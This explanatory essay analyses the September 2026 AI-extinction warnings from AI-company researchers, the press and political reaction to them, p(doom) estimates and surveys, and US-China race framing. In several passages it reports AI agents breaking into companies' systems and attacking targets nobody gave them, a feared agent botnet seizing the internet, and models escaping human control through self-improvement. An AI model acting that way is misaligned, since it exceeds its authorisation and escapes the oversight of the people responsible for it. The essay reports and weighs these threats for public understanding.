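Other researchers had said much the same to far fewer people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon's post with two earlier resignations. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed more than the argument, because most Americans had turned against data centres during the spring. AI agents had also broken into real companies' systems over the summer, which made the idea of software escaping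 its makers believable.

Coxon also had help from the media. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent forecaster of AI disaster, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert considers this opportunistic publicity rather than a political campaign, and doubts that anyone involved expected the result.

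Lichtenberg also mentions the "availability cascade", a term that Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran use for a belief that seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's enormous audience is no reason to believe him more than Sharma.

### What the researchers wrote

Coxon made a claim about what other people believe, with a deadline of the end of the decade but no probability. A survey of AI developers could test that claim without establishing whether AI is dangerous. Hubinger gave his own probability for the ten years to September 2036. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quoted Marks as writing that the technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", perhaps in the next few years.

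All three used "could" when describing the deaths, but Coxon was more certain about the technology. "These will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything," he wrote, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). Some of the certainty that readers took from the episode was therefore there from the start. He was more tentative about the remedy, writing that preventing a global race "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to the longer extracts in Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*.

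Hubinger wrote in a later post that current models posed little risk, and that he was worried about a superintelligence that might arise once AI could build smarter versions of itself.

### From the posts to the headlines

Axios opened its report on the three researchers by saying they had warned that AI "could destroy humans this decade". Only Coxon had named that deadline, and Hubinger's ten years run well past it. Further down, Axios wrote, "Nobody is warning AI is an imminent high-level threat," and explained that the researchers feared what would happen once AI could improve itself. The headline, "Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans", did not indicate that the danger lay in systems nobody had built yet, so anyone who read only the headline could easily have thought it meant the chatbot on their phone.

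Axios's reassurance was also slightly too broad. It was right about the models people were using that week, but some insiders did think the danger was close. Marks had written of the next few years, and Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that in the most extreme scenarios events could slip out of control by the end of 2027, as the Hungarian news site Infostart reported in *Az emberiség jövőjét teszik kockára az AI vezető fejlesztői* (2026).

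Other outlets made the estimate sound like a finding. In its explainer on how AI might kill everyone, Axios wrote that researchers had "publicly acknowledged that there's a non-zero chance" of it. The word "acknowledged" implies that the chance was an established fact that researchers had finally admitted. "Non-zero" is also vague, since it could mean one in a billion or one in ten.

PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened its headline with the figure but attributed it to an Anthropic researcher. The British radio station Gaydio began its report with the words "There is a more than 10% chance" and named no source until the end of the sentence, though it quoted Hubinger's caveat about present models immediately afterwards. Briefly's *Shut It Down* described the person warning that AI "Has More Than 10% Chance of Killing All Humans" as a former employee, but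 Hubinger had not left Anthropic. The mistake hid one of the most newsworthy things about his post, that the person in charge of the work had described its state so bluntly.

The press mostly kept the word "could". But Red Hot Cyber, a cybersecurity site, quoted Hubinger as thinking that the percentage "will exceed 10%", apparently after translating his words into another language and back. That wording makes his current estimate sound like a forecast that the risk will grow.

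The harshest rewording of the estimate came from the computer scientist Cal Newport, who doubts the extinction scenario. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argued that AI agents built on today's language models cannot become superintelligent on their own. He nevertheless described the researchers as building what they believed to be a weapon of mass destruction that they "likely can't prevent from accidentally deploying". Hubinger had made no threat, and his estimate that the chance of extinction was above 10 percent did not mean he considered it likely.

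The resignation also has an entry in an automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The entry, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), includes an AI-generated summary that describes Hubinger as "admitting" that Anthropic lacks a clear solution. The page carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's views, but a count of the monitor's entries would still include the resignation among events involving AI systems.

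Many of these reports quoted Hubinger somewhere, so a careful reader could find his original claim. The Next Web said explicitly that the figure was his personal estimate, not a company forecast or a measurement, and that many serious researchers put it far lower.

### From the headlines to Washington

By Wednesday 9 September, politicians were treating the posts as a confession. Common Dreams quoted Sanders as saying that the people building the technology "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". He kept the "could", but "admit" gives an opinion extra weight, because listeners tend to believe people who speak against their own interest. Whether the companies had an interest in staying silent was in dispute, though Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon had left two months before his shares would have vested. Abdul El-Sayed described what AI's builders believe in almost the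 same words as Coxon.

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, went further than Sanders. "This is an emergency," he wrote, and he asked for hearings and a ban on superintelligence. This was a securitising move of the kind described earlier, and it came about a day after Coxon's post. But Casar and Sanders had joined forces on the ban the week before, so they were citing Coxon as a witness for a measure they already wanted.

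The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", Lichtenberg reported. In Britain the former minister Darren Jones cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a new multinational treaty. On Thursday Barack Obama urged Democrats to put AI at the centre of their agenda, and on Friday Hillary Clinton told a television audience that AI leaders "are basically saying, 'Stop us before something really bad happens'". Clinton's paraphrase presented an estimate as a plea to be stopped. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* described the two Democrats as urging their party to treat AI as "an acute national security crisis".

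Anthropic's chief executive joined others in raising the alarm on Saturday 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). He worried that AI was speeding up the development of better AI, and that agents had already attacked targets nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

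This claim differs from Hubinger's. It concerns an economic disaster with a much nearer deadline, and Amodei attached no probability to it. He introduced it as "my worry", but Infobae's Spanish-language article *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) presented it as his estimate ("según su estimación").

Amodei's remedy was also milder than a pause. He wrote that pacing meant giving companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, not halting development. Anthropic committed to one step, giving evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Infobae observed that the only thing the company promised to do alone was to let outsiders watch it. Slowing down depended on others, first through coordination among companies in democratic countries, which Amodei thought would need government support, and then through an attempt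 at agreement with authoritarian governments.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators similar access, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace*. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. The Los Angeles Times, though, wrote that all three men had "issued exceptional calls" for collaboration, and that Coxon's message had prompted Amodei's essay. The timing makes that plausible, but the essay does not name Coxon and gives other reasons.

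On 15 September, the day after Trump dismissed such fears as a hoax, nearly 300 people met in a Washington ballroom for the Pro-Human Assembly. The organiser, the Future of Life Institute, had published 33 principles for its "pro-human" movement in March, six months before Coxon resigned. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reported that Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Within a week, proposals had ranged from Amodei's slower pace and Coxon's possible temporary ban to Sanders's permanent one.

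Sanders also argued that society should not let developers continue if their leaders admit that they are losing control of the technology. Amodei had written that self-improving AI *could* advance beyond human control if companies left it unchecked. Sanders had some grounds for using the present tense, since developers had lost control of particular agents that summer, but Amodei was warning mainly about more powerful future systems.

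Sanders and Bannon wanted different responses to AI, and nobody could tell from Hubinger's estimate which of them was right. Bannon, who spoke right after Sanders, told the audience, "We're not doomers." He wanted to remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories and restrict exchanges of chips and knowledge with China. Sanders hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a pause.

### What a p(doom) figure is

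Researchers call a number like Hubinger's a p(doom), short for "probability of doom", meaning a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Engineers can calculate a jet engine's failure rate from past failures and flying hours, but Hubinger has no comparable record for superintelligence. His figure means he thinks extinction by AI within ten years is more likely than drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten.

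Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. The comparison is fair about what risks people would tolerate but misleading about the evidence, because Boeing's figure would rest on tests and crash records. Axios noted that inside an AI company, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented.

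Such judgements can still be good or bad. When a forecaster gives many different events a 10 percent chance, about one in ten of them should happen. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction this way, and even survival would reveal little about whether the forecast was good. Suppose someone thinks Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent and a sceptic's estimate of 1 percent are equally likely to be right. After ten years without extinction, their confidence in Hubinger's estimate should fall only from 50 percent to about 48 percent, because survival was likely under both estimates.

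The time frame matters more than most headlines allowed. Suppose the risk is exactly 10 percent over ten years and equally high in each of them. If *r* is the yearly risk, the chance of surviving all ten years is

(1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.9, which gives *r* ≈ 0.0105,

or about 1.05 percent a year. That is slightly more than the average American's present chance of dying in a year from all causes combined.

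The period from September 2026 to the end of 2030 is about 4.3 years, so at this constant rate the risk by the end of the decade would be

1 − 0.9^0.43 ≈ 0.044,

or about 4 percent. A constant rate doesn't fit Hubinger's reasoning very well, though, because he thinks present models are low-risk and fears later ones. If the yearly risk started at zero and rose steadily, only about 2 percent would fall before the end of 2030. If all of it fell evenly within the next five years, the figure would be nearly 9 percent. "10 percent within the next decade" is compatible with all of these. Anyone who attaches Hubinger's number to Coxon's deadline is making a claim that neither of them made. Hubinger did write "more than" 10 percent, so each result is a minimum for its pattern of risk.

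### The range of estimates

Published estimates range from zero for Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, to nearly 100 percent for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). That paper puts Geoffrey Hinton at about 50 percent, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts him at 10 to 20 percent. Both drew on a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. Since two academic reviews can disagree this much about one person's opinion, small differences between people's figures are weak evidence that their views differ.

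Surveys are better than lists of celebrities, but their questions vary. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. The median answer to one version of the extinction question was 5 percent, but a minority with very high estimates raised the mean to 16.2 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 covering a smaller catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

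| Who | Event | By when | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | None stated | Above 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Human extinction | A few decades | None stated | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | None stated | 25% |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | No date | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | About 50% |
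| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power | No date | None | 5% |
| AI experts, 2026 (median) | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people | 2050 | Slow progress / rapid progress | 1% / 5% |
| Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site (mean) | Extinction or near-extinction through AI | 2100 | None | About 3% |

Hubinger's estimate is high compared with those in the 2026 survey. The median expert surveyed gave the smaller catastrophe a 1 percent chance by 2030 and a 5 percent chance by 2050, even if AI advanced rapidly. Hubinger put the chance of everyone dying by 2036 at more than 10 percent. The survey closed before the summer's incidents, so some of those experts may have since become more worried.

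Amodei's fear has much wider support. The same survey asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, which would include his botnet. The median expert gave such an event a 62 percent chance by 2050, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) 70 percent, and the general public 35 percent. If the event does happen, the experts saw a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives roughly a 16 percent chance by that year. People who reject the extinction estimates therefore still have good reason to prepare for serious damage.

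### Why experts differ

Some of the disagreement disappears when each figure is stated with its event, date and condition. Christiano's 50 percent applies only if companies race ahead, and he hopes they won't. In the November sequel to his essay, Amodei objects to imagining AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern the systems. This is a good reason to be careful with any single p(doom) figure, which also doesn't show how much a pause would change the risk.

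Much of the remaining disagreement is about what happens when AI helps to build AI. Amodei fears progress too fast for people to understand or control. Lambert expects "lossy self-improvement", in which AI becomes superhuman at mathematics and programming but stays weak at other kinds of reasoning, while human decisions about money and computing power slow progress. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes biological risks and attacks on infrastructure seriously. He also grants that the insiders he disagrees with have repeatedly forecast AI's abilities better than he did. That record counts in their favour, but it doesn't show that they are right about what those abilities will lead to.

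*The Economics of p(doom)* describes a similar division between experts who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Some forecasters in the 2026 survey expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity, but others were less confident that the rules would come in time.

Knowledge of the arguments may also affect how much experts worry. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts with great technical skill had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Sceptics might worry more if they read more about safety, but it might equally be that people who already worry are the ones who read about it. The survey's finding alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

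Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of about 50 percent among people at a Harvard talk on the subject, surveyed before it began. They had chosen to attend, and they were asked a slightly different question from the one put to researchers in 2023. Critics have suspected a milder version of this problem in the researcher survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported concerns that the survey leaned towards alarm, partly because the group behind it had received money from funders who promote effective altruism, a movement much concerned with extinction. Katja Grace, who led the survey, has since defended it in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, arguing that people underrated its methods because of misunderstandings.

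Company insiders see models that outsiders cannot, but they are also a selected group, because they chose to work on a technology they expected to transform the world. Lambert thinks the atmosphere in the laboratories distorts their judgement. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that analysts should examine how a disaster could actually happen and the assumptions behind seemingly precise numbers.

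### Two months later

By November, some warnings were about an imminent threat. Christiano thought there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government, as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Axios's statement that nobody was warning of an imminent threat had been fair in September but was now out of date. Christiano was still an outlier. Mother Jones reported that most people in the small AI safety community thought the extreme risks were more likely to be a few years away.

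Christiano's estimates also changed in the retelling. In September he had written that if people built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people "could die" as a result. In November, Twyman's small newsletter, *Why Humans Should Remain in the Loop*, attributed to him the claim that most people will die in an AI-related event before the end of the decade. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes a more careful summary by the interviewer, in which Christiano saw a one-in-three chance, without any slowdown, of superintelligence *powerful enough* to overthrow the government within a year. That forecast is about what AI could do and doesn't estimate how likely it is to do it.

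The main new evidence was a report of 5 November by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. The finding is directly relevant to the fear of runaway self-improvement. But Anthropic removed the most important data from the published version, saying competitors could use it, so outsiders could not check how well it supported the conclusion. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who shares much of Christiano's alarm, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

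## The rival emergency of losing to China

Donald Trump responded to the September warnings in a series of posts on Monday 14 September 2026. He wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, said only China was happy about it, and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He finished by telling "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware, according to TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'*.

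Trump dismissed one claim about national survival and made another. Race framing presents AI as a contest with China that the United States must win to stay safe, and it has the same parts as the alarm it answers. China is the threat, American power is at stake, the race sets the deadline, and the demand is that nobody slow the companies down. In securitisation theory, this demand is also a request for an exception, because governments normally regulate dangerous products and Trump wanted this one left largely alone.

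### What Trump, Johnson and Vance said

Trump was vague about what winning would mean. In Ireland on 13 September, he told reporters that "negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen", and argued that winning would itself help to deal with the risks, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). In a later interview, he said the winner would gain enormous power and influence, according to Arab48's *ترامب يقلل من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي ويضع التفوق على الصين في المقدمة* (2026). The former Fox News host Bill O'Reilly was more specific, saying in IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) that Trump believes China would turn AI into a weapon and "dominate the world".

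"Hoax" and "whoever wins AI, wins" are in tension. If AI is powerful enough to decide which country dominates the world, it is probably powerful enough to do terrible damage when it goes wrong. Someone can hold both views, since nuclear weapons are immensely powerful and governments have so far kept control of them. But they would need to argue that people can control AI too. In September, Trump argued that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

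The Los Angeles Times wrote that Trump blamed the backlash on a conspiracy "perpetuated by China". In the posts it quoted, he said only that China was pleased. He came closer to the accusation in a phone call to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference. Trump said critics of AI were playing into the hands of people who did not want it to happen, and "that could also be China", as quoted in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. He gave no evidence of Chinese involvement.

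Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, argued more narrowly on 13 September that "we cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us". He wanted to balance that danger against "making sure the models are safe", without smothering American innovation. He objects to stopping, which Sanders wants, but his argument leaves room for audits and safety tests unless those would also make the country lose its lead.

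Vice President J.D. Vance said he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies "begging the government to regulate them" and thought it looked like "a bit of a trojan horse", according to a quotation that the journalist Rupar (2026) posted on 14 September. Mint's *JD Vance Warns AI Regulation Push Could Be A ‘Trojan Horse’* connects the remark to China, reporting that Vance wanted "smart" rules that would not weaken America's technological edge.

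Vance also took the danger more seriously than Trump did. He told an AI summit in Los Angeles that if the companies were building Frankenstein's monster, they should stop and give other firms the tools to defend themselves against it. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *„Dacă tot creați monstrul lui Frankenstein, opriți-vă* reported this, citing The Guardian. But a company that stops alone may lose its place to one that carries on, and Trump and Johnson fear the same would happen to the country.

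### How Trump's position moved

On 24 September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Two days later the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On 29 September Trump announced a voluntary safety accord under which the leading companies would police themselves, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

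He went further in a *60 Minutes* interview that CBS broadcast on 8 November, days after the Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. He also said he would work with Democrats on AI safety. The interviewer, Ross Douthat, reminded him that some industry leaders saw a 10 percent chance of AI destroying humanity. According to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, Trump replied that the risk was less real than people said, that the Justice Department could manage it, and that he had told the head of one big AI company to be ready to go to prison.

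This was a real change, because a manageable risk is different from a hoax, but it was smaller than the headlines suggested. Trump had already said in Ireland, "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that." His chosen remedy, the threat of prison, may make an executive more careful, but it has no effect on an AI system that has already escaped.

On 19 November Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that he opposed regulation that would hold the industry back. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) makes this sound like a return to his September position. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) describes his target as global rules, whereas Douthat had asked about working with Democrats in Congress, so the two statements are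 compatible.

The next day Trump said he and Xi had agreed to do "some joint guardrails", without giving specifics. At the same news conference he threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centres abroad, because he said China would "take all of them", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is broader than the understanding Biden reached with Xi in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons.

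Trump still had not accepted a binding rule. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026) reports that he had encouraged "self-policing" and bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. O'Reilly said he would be surprised if Trump vetoed a law on AI. Trump kept his condition that the United States must stay ahead of China.

### The bargain behind race framing

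The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who teaches at Peking University, describes race framing as a bargain he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). It is the belief that each extra month of speed adds more to national security than oversight could, so a country should win first and write the rules afterwards. If the United States and China both reason this way, each drops its safeguards because of the other and both end up less safe. The paper's title plays on the "mutually assured destruction" of the Cold War.

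Some of his evidence comes from what companies told the White House in March 2025, when it was seeking advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and argued that state laws could undermine national security. Google wrote of a "global AI competition" and wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic supported the effort to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance" and asked the government to remove barriers to deploying AI quickly.

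These submissions show that three competing companies all invoked rivalry with China to ask for things they wanted. They are weaker evidence that all three wanted to be free of oversight, because Anthropic also asked for federal agencies that could "rapidly assess any powerful AI system".

Politicians made the same argument. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing in 2025, he said America should beat China by out-innovating it, without burdening developers with "European-style regulations". His emphasis has since changed. In September 2026 he told CNN that "we need substantially more regulation when it comes to AI", according to The American Conservative's *Potential Vance Challengers Adopt AI Criticism Ahead Of ’28*. The magazine lists him, Josh Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, among the Republicans who may run against Vance in 2028 as critics of the industry.

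Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, a technology policy campaign group, told TechRadar that lobbyists had spent more than a decade using "the boogeyman of China" to avoid regulation. Her claim has some historical support. Abiri cites notes that Mark Zuckerberg prepared for a 2018 Senate appearance, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The argument could still be correct even if it benefits the people who make it.

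Abiri thinks the bargain makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules cause delays long enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than rushing takes away. Trump and Johnson also assume that the lead is small enough to lose and that China would not hold itself back.

### Whether there is a finish line

Most technological contests never end. One country builds a better aircraft or phone, others copy it, and the leader has to keep working to stay ahead. The claim "Whoever wins AI, wins" makes sense only if the contest over AI, unlike most others, can end.

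Many people in the industry think the race has a finish line. According to the Los Angeles Times, they expect the first company to master recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, to advance so fast that nobody could catch up. Hubinger and Amodei fear this same process, so the most serious case for treating AI as a race rests on the same forecast as the extinction warnings. People who expect self-improvement to be slow and patchy, as Nathan Lambert does, have less reason to fear a permanent defeat by China, while those who expect it to be explosive have to explain why the American company that got there first would stay in control of what it had made.

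Abiri argues that leads in AI disappear quickly. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

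Abiri gives several reasons why rivals catch up. The cost of running a model fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in about two years. Developers publish many models for anyone to download, and researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched a leading OpenAI model in January 2025 with a reported training cost of $6 million, though he notes that its full development costs were probably much higher.

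These figures are nearly two years old, and some of them overstate the convergence. As two models approach the top score on a test, the gap between their scores has to shrink, even if one is much better at harder work. Votes on chatbot answers are also weak evidence of which country is better at hacking or at automating research. Above all, the figures come from a period when AI did far less of the work of building AI, so they can't rule out a finish line later on. Abiri calls the promise of a durable lead "false" in his summary, but in his discussion he says only that leads "will likely not last very long". He also concedes that the bargain might be rational if a single year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits. The record of past leads does little to settle whether it would.

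### How far ahead the United States is

Trump told CBS that China was about a year behind. He gave no source, but the estimate is not absurd. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and in late 2026 they were some months behind the leading American ones. Public comparisons leave out models that companies on both sides have not released, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

The gap in computing power looks much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This roughly 14-fold gap is between two sites rather than two countries, but it is in line with the tenfold national advantage that Abiri cites from 2025.

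A country can be far ahead in chips and only slightly ahead in models, because clever engineering and copying make up for some of the missing hardware. Which lead matters more depends on how future progress happens. If thousands of AI agents do the research, each will need computing power, and the American lead in chips could become a growing lead in models. In that case, the United States has more room for caution than Johnson's remark implies.

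If China always catches up within months, hurrying gains the United States only months, unless it can secure a lasting advantage in that time. Yet people usually cite the small lead as a reason to hurry.

### What regulation would cost

Different rules would use up the lead at very different speeds. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead, which is Trump's figure, and China keeps up its present pace. A rule that holds back every new model for a three-month safety test costs three months once and leaves a lead of nine. A rule that slows American progress by a fraction *s* wears the lead away gradually. If *L* is the lead in months, the time until China draws level is

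*T* = *L* ÷ *s*.

If the lead *L* is 12 months, a 10 percent slowdown would use it up in ten years, a 50 percent slowdown in two, and a complete pause in one.

The real effect of a delay would be harder to calculate. If AI speeds up its own development, a one-month delay now could become a delay of several months later. If Chinese companies make progress partly by copying American models, slowing America would slow them too, and the lead would last longer. And if the true lead is only three months, the safety test alone would eliminate it. Still, Johnson's objection is a strong argument against a long moratorium but a weak one against a short test. Anthropic's six-week training delay used up about a ninth of a one-year lead, if we ignore its American rivals.

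Nobody in this argument has good measurements of how much safety rules delay AI development. Abiri says well-designed regulation often helps innovation, but he acknowledges that much of the research is about environmental rules. One review he cites found that those rules generally had small effects on competitiveness, which is encouraging but may not carry over to AI. The company warnings he quotes contain phrases like "burdensome" and "bogging down innovation", but no estimate of how much delay a particular rule would cause.

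### Whether China would hold back

"China has no guardrails, by the way," Trump said in the CBS interview. This is wrong as stated. Chinese rules from 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public to file their algorithms with the government, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values", as Abiri describes. Douthat replied that China had the guardrails of a totalitarian state. Trump answered that whatever Xi says is law there, which comes close to conceding the point.

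Those guardrails mostly help the party control what people read. A chatbot could satisfy the censors and still be dangerously good at breaking into computers. China also eased its draft rules before adopting them, dropping a requirement that companies get a licence in advance. Some scholars think it did so to help its industry compete. Chinese leaders also frame AI as a race. In 2018 Xi told officials that China must occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies.

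Chinese officials have nevertheless begun to describe the dangers of AI much as alarmed Americans do. On the day of Trump's "hoax" posts, China's spy chief warned that AI could endanger the Communist Party's hold on the country. In November an essay in Qiushi, the party's theory journal, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to work together on AI security and keep the technology under human control. Gold (2026) had already noted in September, in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, that Trump's wish to leave AI alone contrasted even with Xi's position.

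There are reasons to discount some of this. A country that is behind gains when the country ahead slows down, so Xi risks little by recommending caution. China's foreign ministry also responded to the American debate in September by complaining of "fearmongering", and Beijing has resisted international frameworks that might limit its progress. The spy chief's warning is more persuasive because it is self-interested, since a party that tolerates no rival centre of power has its own reasons to fear a system that nobody controls.

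None of these statements shows that China would slow down, let alone allow inspectors to check. Washington hasn't offered that either. Before the September summit, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each country saw the other as the problem. Trump's prediction that China will build the technology whatever America does is reasonable, but neither government has seriously tested it by offering limits that would bind both.

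### Losing the country on the way to winning

Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, attacked the race argument in June 2025, calling the claim that regulation would make the United States lose to China a "fraud". He pointed out in a press release that China had introduced some of the world's earliest AI rules between 2021 and 2023 and had still produced DeepSeek's models. An aide told Axios that companies and investors had made clear to Murphy on a trip to Silicon Valley that March that they thought everything was worth it to beat China.

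Murphy wanted to "beat China in the race for advanced AI", but "not at any cost". He feared that AI without rules would eliminate so many jobs and damage American culture so badly that China would win "because we destroy ourselves along the race route". This is also a claim about national survival, and it needs the same scrutiny. The DeepSeek example shows that a country can have AI rules and a strong industry, though it doesn't show how much faster the industry would have moved without them. The prediction of self-destruction rests mainly on job losses, where the evidence so far is mixed. His most useful point is that a country can be first to a technology and still end up weaker if it handles the consequences badly.

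That same month, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, told a House committee on competition with China that America was in two races. One was a familiar contest for commercial, military and political advantage. The other was a race to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time and our own creation". In his written testimony, he said this second race "cannot be won – only survived".

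Beall therefore recommended opposite policies for the two races. To win the first, he wanted to protect American technology better and to pursue "deregulation and acceleration" so that soldiers and allies could get American AI sooner. For the second, he proposed a narrow dialogue with Beijing about superintelligence, which might lead to a deal if each side could verify what the other was doing. He compared this to the superpowers stepping back from nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

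The distinction is valuable because it shows how someone can want to outcompete China and still refuse to race it to superintelligence. But it is hard to apply because the same companies, chips and models serve both races, so a policy that speeds up commercial competition will tend to speed up the race to superintelligence too. To separate the two, governments would need to agree on a line that commercial AI must not cross, perhaps a limit on how far systems may improve themselves without human review, and a way to check compliance. Beall doesn't say in his short testimony where that line should be.

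### The best case for racing

The best argument for race framing starts from the assumption that the warnings are right and superintelligence is very dangerous. If the United States alone stopped work on it, Chinese companies would carry on, catch up after a year or so, and then face the same temptation to go further, under a government that allows less public criticism. The pause would have delayed the danger and moved it to China, and America would have lost its lead without making a catastrophe much less likely.

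A year's delay could still be worth having if researchers used it to learn how to control such systems. But they may need to study the most advanced models, and America would have stopped building them. America would also have less to offer in a negotiation, because China would have little reason to make concessions in return for restraint that America was already showing.

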